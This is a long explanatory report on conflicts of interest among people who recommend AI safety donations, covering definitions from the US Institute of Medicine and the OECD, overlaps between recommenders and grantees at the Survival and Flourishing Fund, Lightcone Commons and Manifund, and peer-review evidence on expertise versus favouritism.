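# Conflicts of interest among people who publish AI safety donation recommendations

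## What counts as a conflict of interest when someone recommends where to donate?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work happens in small nonprofits that depend on donations. Few donors have time to investigate these groups, so most follow recommenders, people who publish or share their judgment about which AI safety groups to fund. Recommenders have often worked at the groups, taken money from the same funders or made friends among the staff. Any such relationship between a recommender and a grantee (the person or organisation that would get the money) is a tie if it could affect the recommendation.

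In an invented but typical case, a donor with $5,000 to give finds a list of ten AI safety groups, with a page of reasoning on each. The author's top pick is a small research nonprofit where they worked for two years. They left on good terms and still have lunch with some of the staff. Nothing in the entry is false, and the author may well know better than any outsider whether the group spends its money sensibly. But the donor can't tell how much of the ranking comes from that knowledge and how much from affection, and would probably want to know about the old job before giving.

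### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition comes from medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), written by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine and published by the National Academies, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. The committee drew on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. For a doctor who takes fees from drug companies, the primary interest is the patient's welfare and the fees are a secondary interest. For someone who recommends donations, the primary interest is sound advice about where money will do the most good. Secondary interests are the other things the adviser cares about, such as income, friendship and standing.

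The author of the invented list no longer draws a salary from the top pick but still has secondary interests in it. Donations help keep the author's friends employed, the author might want to return one day, and two years there will look better on a CV if the group is admired than if it has folded. The committee called most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable, and objected to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. It said conflict rules focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate than friendship or ambition, not because it is necessarily more corrupting. This matters for AI safety giving because many of the ties are social.

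A conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone. The committee insisted that finding one is a judgment about the situation, "and not about the professional who happens to be ...". It gave three reasons not to rely on the common assurance that a friendship would never influence someone. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, a serious attempt would intrude on a lot of private lives, and influence can work without the person noticing. The committee also explained why critics can't just judge the decision and leave the friendship alone, as people often suggest. Many of those who rely on the decision lack the knowledge to judge it, those who have the knowledge may find out too late, and many decisions are close calls for which someone could give plausible reasons either way. Choosing between two AI safety groups is very often a close call.

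Rules for public officials usually add some labels. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* (2003), an official has an actual conflict when private interests could improperly influence official duties, a potential conflict when that would happen if the official took on certain duties later, and an apparent conflict when private interests only seem able to have such an influence. More recent slides from the OECD (2026) use "perceived" for the last of these and bring in a reasonable observer who could see a conflict even where none exists. Carried over to donation advice:

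- **Actual:** the author is negotiating to rejoin the top pick while writing the list. (The guidelines note that people widely regard job talks of this sort as a conflict.)
- **Potential:** the author's partner works at a group that the author has never reviewed but might review next year.
- **Perceived:** the author shares a surname with the group's director, and the two are unrelated.

The Institute of Medicine committee disliked the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because it implies that a conflict is only an appearance until somebody favours the secondary interest, and because it lets suspicious or ill-informed people accuse anyone. The dispute is partly about words, since the OECD guidelines don't require an actual conflict to have done damage either. They class a case as misconduct once a private interest has corrupted a decision. The committee's point still matters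 to donors, because they can't see a recommender's motives. "It was only a perceived conflict" is a good defence when the reader has the facts wrong, as with the surname, but a poor one when the reader has to take the recommender's motives on trust.

A definition can also be too broad. Harvard's Ash Center describes a case that Thompson and a co-author, Fung, use as a warning. In their example, overzealous rules barred an education economist from working on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, like tens of millions of other Americans. AI safety is such a small field that a rule counting every acquaintance as a conflict would disqualify nearly everyone with relevant knowledge.

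How severe a conflict is matters more than whether one exists. The National Academies text lists six factors for judging severity. Three concern how likely the influence is: how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the person has. The other three concern the possible harm: how important the primary interest is, how far the consequences reach, and who the person answers to. Two common remedies are disclosure, which means telling colleagues or readers about a tie, and recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of one.

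### Who recommends, and what they control

Discretion, reach and accountability vary a great deal from one kind of recommender to another.

An independent reviewer evaluates groups without holding a post at any funder, and publishes the reasoning. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), for example, an individual donor explains why they prioritise AI policy work and gives shallow reviews of the relevant organisations. Such a reviewer controls their own donation and whatever influence the text has. A blogger controls much the same things but starts with a large readership. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published a long annotated list of charities, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Both kinds of writer can decide what to include without anyone's approval.

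Fund managers decide which grants to make with money pooled from many donors. Those donors rely on the judgment of a few people, whose ties can affect it. Longview, which advises philanthropists, runs a fund for risks from emerging technology that took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, and it tells donors that they needn't investigate individual organisations. EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to make early grants, mostly below $150,000. It succeeds the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund stepped back, they chose to close it because they believed that donors had trusted them in particular.

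A regrantor gets a budget from a funder and donates it at their own discretion. Manifund (2026), a platform that runs a regranting programme for AI safety, had 13 regrantors in 2025, who gave away $2 million in total. For 2026 it proposed 10 to 15 regrantors with starting budgets of $100,000 each. Manifund pitches the programme to donors "less enmeshed in AI safety", who can rely on a regrantor's expertise and wide network. It says many of the best regrantors have been employees of AI labs. Manifund reviews the grants before paying them, but donors cannot veto them.

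In the S-process, several evaluators each rank projects by estimating how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. The funder decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and software splits the money accordingly. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve people took part in that year's round for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, which recommended $34.33 million in funding. One enthusiastic evaluator can direct a lot of money, though the others have a chance to argue first.

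Foundation employees investigate possible grants and recommend them to their superiors. At Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, a grant investigator has to satisfy a manager and any other approvers, and the legal team reviews the investigator's ties. An employee there has less freedom than a blogger but can influence far more money. This influence also affects donors who never read the employee's recommendations. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, an account of one attempt to evaluate AI safety charities, describes a common worry that a project may not be worth funding if the big funders have passed on it. Donors who reason this way treat a foundation's decision not to fund a project as a recommendation against it, even if the foundation says nothing publicly.

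One person can fill several of these roles. By 2025, Mowshowitz had served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the blog list grew out of that work. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, contains a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a policy group that Mowshowitz advises and helps with fundraising, followed by a set of donation picks.

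### The ties and which way they push

The table below lists the main kinds of tie. An "own organisation" is a group that the recommender runs, works for, sits on the board of or has a financial stake in. The effects are inferred from the incentives, not measured, and a given tie may have no effect.

| Tie | How it could make advice too kind | How it could make advice too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Own organisation | Donations support the recommender's salary, standing or investment | A recommender anxious to look fair ranks it too low, or marks down groups that compete with it |
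| Past employer | Loyalty, friends still on the staff, hopes of returning, a CV that gains from the group's success | A bad departure, or old grievances about a boss who has since left |
| Funder or recipient of funds | A recipient doesn't want to offend the people who pay; a funder wants an earlier bet to look wise | A rejected applicant resents the funder; a funder holds one late report against a group for years |
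| Shared home | Criticism makes for awkward breakfasts, and good intentions are visible every day | Household quarrels colour the view of a housemate's work |
| Partner or relative | The household may depend on the grantee's payroll | A separation or family feud turns goodwill into hostility |
| Close friend | Affection, and the benefit of the doubt on weak results | The recommender overcorrects, or knows a friend's faults and not a stranger's |
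| Collaborator | Praise for joint work is partly praise for oneself | Disputes over credit or direction |
| Rival | Rare; perhaps a wish to seem generous | The two compete for donors, staff or the credit for being right |
| Shared doctrine | Groups that reason as the recommender does look competent | Groups with another theory of the problem look confused |

Written policies mostly cover the conflicts in the table's middle column. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* aims to prevent improper gain for staff, their families and their other close relations, as well as the impression of unfairness. Grant investigators must disclose family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, past employers, and mentors or mentees. A catch-all clause covers anything else that might cause a conflict, but the public summary doesn't mention rivals or housemates. The OECD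 guidelines do mention people who live in the same household. An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, separated one-off conflicts, such as a grantee paying for an employee's place at an event, from ongoing ones, such as an employee investigating a grant to a friend. Nearly every conflict in the table is ongoing, and by the Institute of Medicine committee's reasoning, a long, close relationship carries more risk than a single payment.

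Ties that make advice too harsh deserve more attention than they seem to get. Readers can question a recommender's excessive praise for a friend's group, but they see nothing when the recommender leaves out a rival, and the rival may never learn why donations didn't come. Undeserved praise also hurts other groups. Our donor has only $5,000, so ranking one group too high takes money from another, perhaps one to which the author has no tie.

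Shared doctrine arguably doesn't belong in the table. The Association of Health Care Journalists does count an ideological interest among the secondary interests that can create a conflict. But a recommender needs some view about where the danger from AI lies in order to rank anything, and donors often pick a recommender because they share that view. Doctrine looks more like a conflict when the recommender's reputation depends on it, because conceding that another school's project is good would then hurt the recommender personally. Otherwise, it is probably better to treat doctrine as a premise that readers should know about.

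### Why readers depend on the recommender's candour

In some fields, a donor could ignore a recommender's conflicts of interest and check the results. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends global health programmes partly using evidence from trials and death rates. AI safety has little comparable evidence, because it aims to prevent disasters that haven't happened, and a research paper or policy briefing may take years to matter, if it ever does. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page describes this as a field where "impact is hard to measure".

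People tend to offer other people's opinions as evidence of success. Manifund leads its case for regranting with the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group. As proof that this worked, it cites Timaeus's later merger with another organisation and a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant is informative because Coefficient Giving investigates its grants, but it shows only that a second recommender agreed with the first. It doesn't show that anyone is safer.

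Recommenders also disagree widely about the same applicants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which had three panels of evaluators, the main panel recommended $12,000 for the research group PIBBSS, a second recommended $1,002,000, and the third recommended nothing. Recusals or the way the panels divided the work may explain some of the gap. Even so, a donor who heard from only one panel would have formed a very different view of PIBBSS depending on which panel it was.

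Donors also can't turn to a neutral rating agency. Giving What We Can assesses charity evaluators and funds, not individual charities, and it had not yet assessed the Transformative AI Fund, though it planned a first look for early 2027. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, one participant gave several reasons why no such agency exists: few people have the skill, large funders gain little by publishing their analyses, people in a tight-knit field share their impressions by word of mouth, and criticising people one knows takes a thick skin. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* attempted an evaluation and found six groups actively seeking donations, but its author was "pretty unsure" how to rank them.

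That leaves the donor relying on what the list's author chooses to say. A diligent reader might find the old job on a professional profile, but would have no way to discover the lunches. Sometimes readers don't even have a name to look up, as with the three of twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round who chose to remain anonymous.

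## How much do recommenders, grantees and employers overlap?

Some of the people who direct money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Manifund also work for groups that raise it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names most of its recommenders and publishes a table of grantees, so anyone can look for the recommenders' own organisations in it. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in July 2026, names its evaluators and their jobs, and Manifund publishes every grant its regrantors make. Where these records allow a check, little of the money clearly went from recommenders to their own groups. Looser ties, such as funding a collaborator or a fellow grantmaker, are much easier to find.

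### Own organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 recommenders in its 2024 round, and six let the fund publish their names. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists them as Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman. In 2025 the fund named nine of its 12 recommenders: Watson, Mowshowitz and Solaiman again, joined by Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. The two announcements name 12 different people in all and give each person's panel (the Main, Freedom or Fairness Track), but not their employers or board seats.

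At least three of the 12 recommenders held a position at a group that received a recommendation in a round in which they served. Mowshowitz advises Balsa Research. Soares is president and Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits.

| Recommender | Group | Round | Total recommended | Of which from the recommender's own track |
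|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Balsa Research | 2024 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Soares and Bourgon | MIRI | 2025 | $1,607,000 | $46,000 |

The two recommendations add up to $1.64 million, or about 3% of the $53.34 million the fund recommended over the two rounds. Only $79,000 of that $1.64 million came from tracks that the groups' own people sat on. These figures are a minimum, because a full count would have to include every board seat and advisory role each recommender held at the time.

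In 2024, when nobody from MIRI was among the named recommenders, the group received $54,000. The next year two of its leaders joined the process and its recommendation grew about thirtyfold. The increase is less concerning than it first looks, because 97% of the 2025 money came from the Freedom Track, which neither of them served on. It was the largest recommendation that track made. MIRI also had to raise donations from other people to receive most of the money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $215,000 was an advance awarded before the round ended, and the remaining $1,392,000 was a matching pledge.

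The remaining $46,000 came from the Main Track, whose six recommenders included Soares and Bourgon. The fund publishes totals for each track, not for each person, so the table doesn't show whether the two ranked MIRI or abstained. All of the money may have come from the other four. The tracks are also open to influence, because recommenders revise their estimates after discussions with each other and the funder, Jaan Tallinn, can adjust the final amounts.

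Balsa's grant is much smaller but harder to separate from Mowshowitz, because all $33,000 came from the Freedom Track, where he was one of three recommenders. The grant was 1% of the track's recommended total that year, but it was not trivial for a group that was mostly a one-person operation until May 2026. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they object to, and the fund then puts an asterisk beside the grantee's name. None did so for Balsa. Mowshowitz was a recommender again in 2025, and that year's table lists no grant to Balsa.

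How much overlap one finds also depends on whether one counts grants that a recommender's group receives on behalf of other projects. Charities often receive such grants for projects without charitable status. In 2025 MIRI was due to receive half of a $593,000 recommendation for the Eisenstat Research Program in this way. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, won $1,311,000 for its own work and was the receiving charity for another four recommendations worth $1,197,000. The money received for other projects was for other people's research, but the arrangement gives the charity a working relationship with those projects, and often a fee.

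A search for recommenders funding their own organisations also misses grants from one recommender to another. In 2024 the Main Track recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund. All three advise donors or distribute money themselves. A donor who consults the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table and then Longview for a second opinion is consulting a grantmaker and one of its grantees, though the two may still disagree.

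### The evaluators at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened a version of the S-process to more funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with further rounds every three months. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, picks most of the evaluators, and is one of them. The launch post named seven evaluators for the first round and an eighth, Katja Grace, for later ones. It also listed their positions, which makes overlaps easier to check. The table lists those positions alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for the same organizations.

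| Evaluator | Post | Group's recommendation, 2024 | Group's recommendation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Chief executive, Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,311,000 |
| Nate Soares | President, MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, MIRI | (as above) | (as above) |
| Caleb Parikh | Managing director, ARM Fund; head of the Long-Term Future Fund | $530,000 (ARM Fund) | None listed |
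| Zvi Mowshowitz | Newsletter author; adviser to Balsa Research | $33,000 | None listed |
| Yafah Edelman | Chief strategy officer, Epoch AI | None listed | None listed |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Blogger | – | – |
| Katja Grace (later rounds) | Lead researcher, AI Impacts | None listed | None listed |

Five of the seven first-round evaluators therefore lead, advise or co-founded groups for which the older programme had recommended about $4.05 million in two years, nearly 8% of everything it recommended. Tallinn was the funder in both of those rounds, and he offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if others matched it. So several of the people advising Tallinn on where to give next belong to groups he has recently supported. This is unsurprising, since he presumably funds people whose judgment he respects.

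The table covers money from an earlier programme, not how the new evaluators used their money. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled its first-round grants and published a report about them on its website, where donors can look up the evaluators' own groups. Evaluators could recommend any organisation, including ones that hadn't applied, and nobody could veto a grant that another funder wanted to make. Funders could read almost all the evaluations before committing money, and could ignore any evaluator they distrusted.

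Some of the money also came from funds that the evaluators manage. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund each planned to put in about $2 million, and Parikh runs both. *Closing the LTFF*, which explains why the Long-Term Future Fund's managers stepped back, says they would oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons. One of those managers, Habryka, runs Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

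Habryka also listed ten people he hoped to recruit, but stressed that none had agreed. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* forecast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $505,000 for the project in 2024 and $2,035,000 in 2025. The list also included Scott Alexander, a recommender for the fund in 2024, and Ajeya Cotra, a former programme director at Coefficient Giving. A platform that looks for evaluators with a strong record in AI safety will keep finding people who have already given or received money in the field.

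### Regrantors and the groups they work with

Manifund's records show grants made by individuals, so the overlap can be seen in more detail. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. Regrantors made 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026. The index doesn't list the regrantors' employers, but many grants include a comment from the regrantor, and a few of those comments mention ties.

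Lightcone Infrastructure raised $238,000 on the platform, including $135,000 from four regrantors. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 and mentioned working at the AI Futures Project, which had been collaborating with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen gave $10,000 and attached a conflict of interest note. Both said that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, a reason to give that is unrelated to the collaboration. The other two, Alexandra Bates and Marius Hobbhahn, gave $75,000 between them and praised much the same things, especially Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue. Lightcone would probably have done well with these regrantors without any collaboration, though perhaps not quite as well.

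The AI Futures Project has also received grants. In May 2025, three other regrantors each gave $5,000 to forecasting and policy research by "the AI 2027 team". So within about a year, the same small group received money from regrantors and employed an active regrantor.

Other grants suggest an unstated tie. In May 2026 Neel Nanda, who mentors young researchers through the MATS training programme, gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". The title suggests the money supported research by people Nanda was mentoring. If so, Nanda knew the work unusually well but also had a stake in its success. Austin Chen wrote of being excited to approve a project called AI Digest and also gave it $10,000 of regranting money, so the same person funded the project and checked the grant for the platform.

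Regrantors also fund the same recipients. Forethought, which researches how to handle the arrival of very capable AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026. That was everything it raised on the platform and about 18% of the year's regranting. Nanda, who gave $200,000 of it, had asked Forethought to apply. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and described the group's work as a major influence on Perez's own research. The next month, four regrantors gave $10,000 each to Transluce, an AI oversight project. Five endorsements of one group are more reassuring if the five people reached them separately than if they talk to each other and read the same things, and the index doesn't show which happened.

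### Entries written by the beneficiary

Grantees sometimes write the recommendations themselves. Mowshowitz's Giving Tuesday post, which replaced the yearly update of the long charity list because Mowshowitz had no time to revise it, includes a fundraising letter by Balsa's Jennifer Chen. Chen asks for $650,000, about twenty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for Balsa in 2024. In a November 2026 roundup of grassroots AI safety groups, the groups wrote most of the entries themselves.

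Texts like these show what a group does and how much money it wants, but they don't help much in judging whether it is better than similar groups, because groups hardly ever recommend competitors in their fundraising appeals. A reader who skims a list and sees praise under each name may mistake it for the compiler's verdict.

### Why the same people turn up on both sides

The most direct cause of the overlap is that evaluating grants is usually a side job. Habryka asked Lightcone Commons evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round. That comes to three or four weeks of full-time work in a first year with four rounds, although Habryka expected many to do more. Few people could live on such a job, so evaluators need another one, and people who know enough about AI safety to be useful tend to work in the field.

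The Long-Term Future Fund chose this arrangement on purpose. *Closing the LTFF* says part of the fund's thesis was to rely on people who spend most of their time doing the kind of work they want grantees to do, such as running organisations or doing safety research, and only a minority of it making grants. The stated reason was that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field, though the post concedes that dedicated staff are a great help in getting through large numbers of small applications. A fund that hired only full-time grantmakers would have fewer conflicts involving a second employer, but according to the post its managers would understand less of what they were funding.

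Outsiders would also find it hard to become evaluators. Lightcone Commons says that information about applicants is scattered across the internet and that many projects take specialist knowledge to judge. It finds evaluators through its own network, built over years of running grant software and the LessWrong forum. When the platform launched, people could become evaluators only if Habryka personally selected them or a funder brought them in.

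Busy donors also tend to start with an evaluator they know, because it saves time. Habryka estimated that a funder who already has a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. One who doesn't know any of the evaluators would need around 10 hours to read their work, and one who wants to choose projects directly would need about 50. Starting with someone they know is sensible for each donor, but it means that donors choose who hands out money based on reputation and acquaintance, before anyone looks at an application.

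Familiarity also shapes the evaluations. Joel Becker gave $150,000 through Manifund to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced the assessment. People in most small professions find out who is good this way, but a group whose staff nobody in the network has met has to make its case in writing.

People also move between these organisations. *EA Funds organisational update*, written when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, says that the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure had both joined the staff of Open Philanthropy, which was also supporting EA Funds. The two organisations decided to put more distance between them, and both chairs planned to step down as chairs. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, some of its managers planned to carry on part-time at the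 ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new head, Lowe Lundin, but one of the departing managers planned to advise it.

Some of the remaining overlap comes from geography. Many AI safety groups and their funders are in the San Francisco Bay Area, with smaller clusters in places such as London and Washington. People there attend the same events and rent desks in the same buildings. Lightcone runs both Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, and LessWrong, a site where much of the field argues in public. A recommender with no financial link to Lightcone may still have spoken at Lighthaven or built a readership on LessWrong.

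### Ties that leave no record

The counts above probably understate how connected the field is, because public records show only some ties. Grant tables don't record friendships or shared homes, and an employer search misses housemates who work for different groups. The counts also don't measure how strong any connection is, since an employer search flags two people who share an employer even if they barely speak.

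When recommenders are anonymous, readers can't check even the ties that would otherwise be easy to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't name the people who filled nine of its 24 recommender seats over the two rounds, so it isn't known whether any of them work for a grantee in the table. Lightcone Commons allows pseudonyms too, although Habryka warned that funders would be less likely to trust an evaluator they couldn't look up.

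Recommenders could publish some of the missing information themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets them publish the estimates they made before and after discussion, provided they protect applicants' privacy and don't identify anonymous colleagues. A recommender from MIRI or Balsa could therefore show how they treated their own group. Lightcone Commons shows evaluators' rankings by default to the funders and other evaluators on the platform, but Habryka invited funders who give away at least $100,000 a year, so the platform isn't intended for a donor with $5,000.

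Data on rejected applicants is the hardest gap to fill. A list of grantees can't show whether ties help, because that requires comparing how often connected and unconnected applicants of similar quality succeed. Ties can also hurt. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the grants programme on Scott Alexander's blog, reports 42 grants from 654 applications and includes "complicated conflicts of interest" among several reasons why good ideas went unfunded.

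## Do close ties make a recommendation better informed or more biased?

Close ties often make a recommendation both better informed and more biased. In the invented list, the author spent two years at the top pick and knows which of its projects ended without an announcement and whether the director listens to criticism. The author also wants the group to do well. A donor needs to know whether the extra knowledge outweighs the favouritism.

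The best evidence comes from science funding, where agencies keep records of who applied, who reviewed the applications and what the applicants later published. In a large study of US medical grants, reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own but also judged them more accurately, and the gain in accuracy slightly outweighed the bias. Studies of closer ties in Sweden and China are less encouraging. Donors to AI safety have to consider both kinds of ties, with much less data.

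### Why a funder might want friends involved

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the case for tolerating ties in *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay on the funder's website. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few huge successes make up for many failures. On this view, a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one that will certainly prevent 500, and missing a rare success is much worse than funding a failure. Karnofsky therefore listed some otherwise sound principles that don't suit this kind of giving, including putting "extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest".

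Karnofsky used himself as an example. His interest in effective giving had led him to befriend and live with people who had the same interest. If he had asked those friends not to advise him or seek funding, he would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. The problem was worse for colleagues who specialised in one cause, because Open Philanthropy deliberately hired people with strong connections in their field, who were sometimes friends with the best potential grantees.

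Karnofsky conceded that ties like these greatly raise the risk of losing objectivity. The proposed safeguards included telling decision-makers about connections, looking hard for counterarguments and asking staff without ties for their views. Even with these safeguards, he expected to want some grants that many friends supported and few outsiders did, and thought refusing them would mean missing some of the best chances of a big success.

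The argument depends on friends being good at spotting successes, which the essay assumes without testing. It also supports hearing about projects from friends more strongly than it supports letting friends judge them. Someone can tell a funder about an unknown researcher and leave the decision to a colleague. A funder who follows Karnofsky will also find favouritism hard to detect. Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, so a run of failed grants to friends would look much like a run of sensible risks.

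Another argument is that judges without inside knowledge have to rely on other signals. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account of research funding, describes how strict conflict rules can push panels towards reviewers from outside the specialty, who judge by the polish of the application, the prestige of the partners and how well the text matches the wording of the funding call. In AI safety, the equivalents might be a polished website and a famous adviser. Prestige often comes from connections too, so a panel of strangers won't necessarily be fairer to an unknown applicant.

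### What friendship does to the evidence

Recommenders may go easy on people they like, and friendship also affects which facts they hear. When a friend's project runs six months late, the recommender hears the reasons over lunch, which may be good ones, but gets no such explanation for a stranger's late project. This makes the comparison unfair to the stranger even if everything the friend said is true.

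Reciprocity adds to this in a field where the same people keep changing roles. Even without a bargain, it is uncomfortable to give a low rating to someone who backed your group last year or may judge it next year.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice than either, and they make agreement among friends weaker evidence than it looks. A recommender who worries about this and asks for other opinions will probably ask people who already agree. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of such a "bubble" and recommended seeking out opposing views, which is sensible but takes effort each time.

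The people who lose most from bias may never apply, so comparing existing applications can't measure their loss. Danielle Li, the economist who ran the US study, said in an American Economic Association interview, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a student from a minority group or a rural institution may decide not to enter a field that looks clubby. An earlier article about the research, Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li asking whether a scientist who expects a biased panel would bother to put effort into an application.

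### How Li separated knowledge from favouritism

If a panel funds more of its members' associates, it may be doing them favours, or the associates may be stronger applicants. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a way to distinguish these explanations at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The detailed figures below come from a 2013 working draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, and may differ slightly from the published ones.

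Li examined 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. Committees of working scientists score these applications, typically with about 30 reviewers at a meeting. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This is a fairly mild tie, as the NIH already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application.

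The method distinguishes favouritism from knowledge by their effects on related applicants. Favouritism helps all of them, good or bad, whereas knowledge helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones because the reviewer can tell which is which. The invented numbers below show how each would change an applicant's chance of funding.

| | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No tie | 15% | 25% |
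| Tie that brings only favouritism | 20% | 30% |
| Tie that brings only knowledge | 10% | 30% |
| Tie that brings both | 15% | 35% |

In simplified form, Li estimated this equation:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × tie + d × (quality × tie)

The term c is the boost that related applicants get regardless of their quality, and Li interpreted it as bias. The term d is how much more the committee responds to quality when an applicant is related, and Li interpreted it as expertise.

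To use the equation, Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for this grant have to show so much preliminary work that they often publish the research even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched the title of each application to papers that the same scientist published within a year of the review, and counted the citations those papers had received by 2008. Funded and unfunded applications with similar scores had similar citation counts, so the grant money didn't seem to inflate the measure.

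Reviewers also tend to cite good scientists, so related applicants would be better on average even without favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers. These applicants differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and how many were temporary. Permanent members have more influence, partly because each gives the first assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member does this for one or two. The two kinds of reviewer had similar scientific records, and so did the applicants they had cited. Any remaining difference in funding should therefore come from the permanent members' greater influence.

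Most of the apparent advantage of being connected disappeared under this comparison. In the raw data, each related permanent member was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding, compared with an average of 21.4%. The gap fell to 0.7 points once Li controlled for the applicants' records and the total number of related reviewers. About 0.5 points was favouritism, roughly the boost an applicant would get from improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation.

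Committees also judged related applicants more accurately. The same improvement in quality raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.67 points when the related reviewer was temporary and by 1.09 points when that reviewer was permanent. Li then compared applications that the same scientist had made to different meetings. In this comparison, an extra related reviewer added about 0.7 points of favouritism, but quality hardly predicted funding unless a reviewer was related to the applicant. This is strong support for insiders, because it suggests that committees without one could barely tell a scientist's better proposals from the worse ones.

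To find out which effect mattered more, Li recalculated every decision as if the committees had treated applicants related to permanent members like anyone else, keeping the number of applications funded at each meeting the same. The decision changed for about 2,500 applications, and 4.5% fewer related applicants won grants. The research funded in this scenario produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, excluding closely linked reviewers would reduce quality by about 3%.

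Li wrote in the published abstract that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning that the knowledge helped slightly more than the favouritism hurt. But Li's measure of quality depends on other scientists' citations. If scientists cite well-connected colleagues too generously, favouring those colleagues will look like good judgment. Li acknowledged that this kind of error would make the study underestimate bias.

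The draft also shows how much committees differ in skill. Making an application one standard deviation better raised its chance of funding by 6.3% on a median committee and by 13.3% on a committee at the 75th percentile. On the worst quarter or so of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded. Ignoring ties would have cut the median figure from 6.3% to 4.7%, which is small compared with the gap between good and bad committees. If recommenders vary as much, a donor should care more about a recommender's judgment than about their ties.

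### Closer ties in Sweden and China

Li's study can't show what happens with colleagues and collaborators, because the NIH excluded them from reviewing. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined these stronger ties among 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. The council refused to release the reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were official documents.

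Five reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence on a scale from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold compared these ratings with the applicants' publication records, allowing for sex, field, university and several other factors. Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants without a tie. An applicant without a tie would have needed about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. The estimate is imprecise because only about one applicant in eight had a tie.

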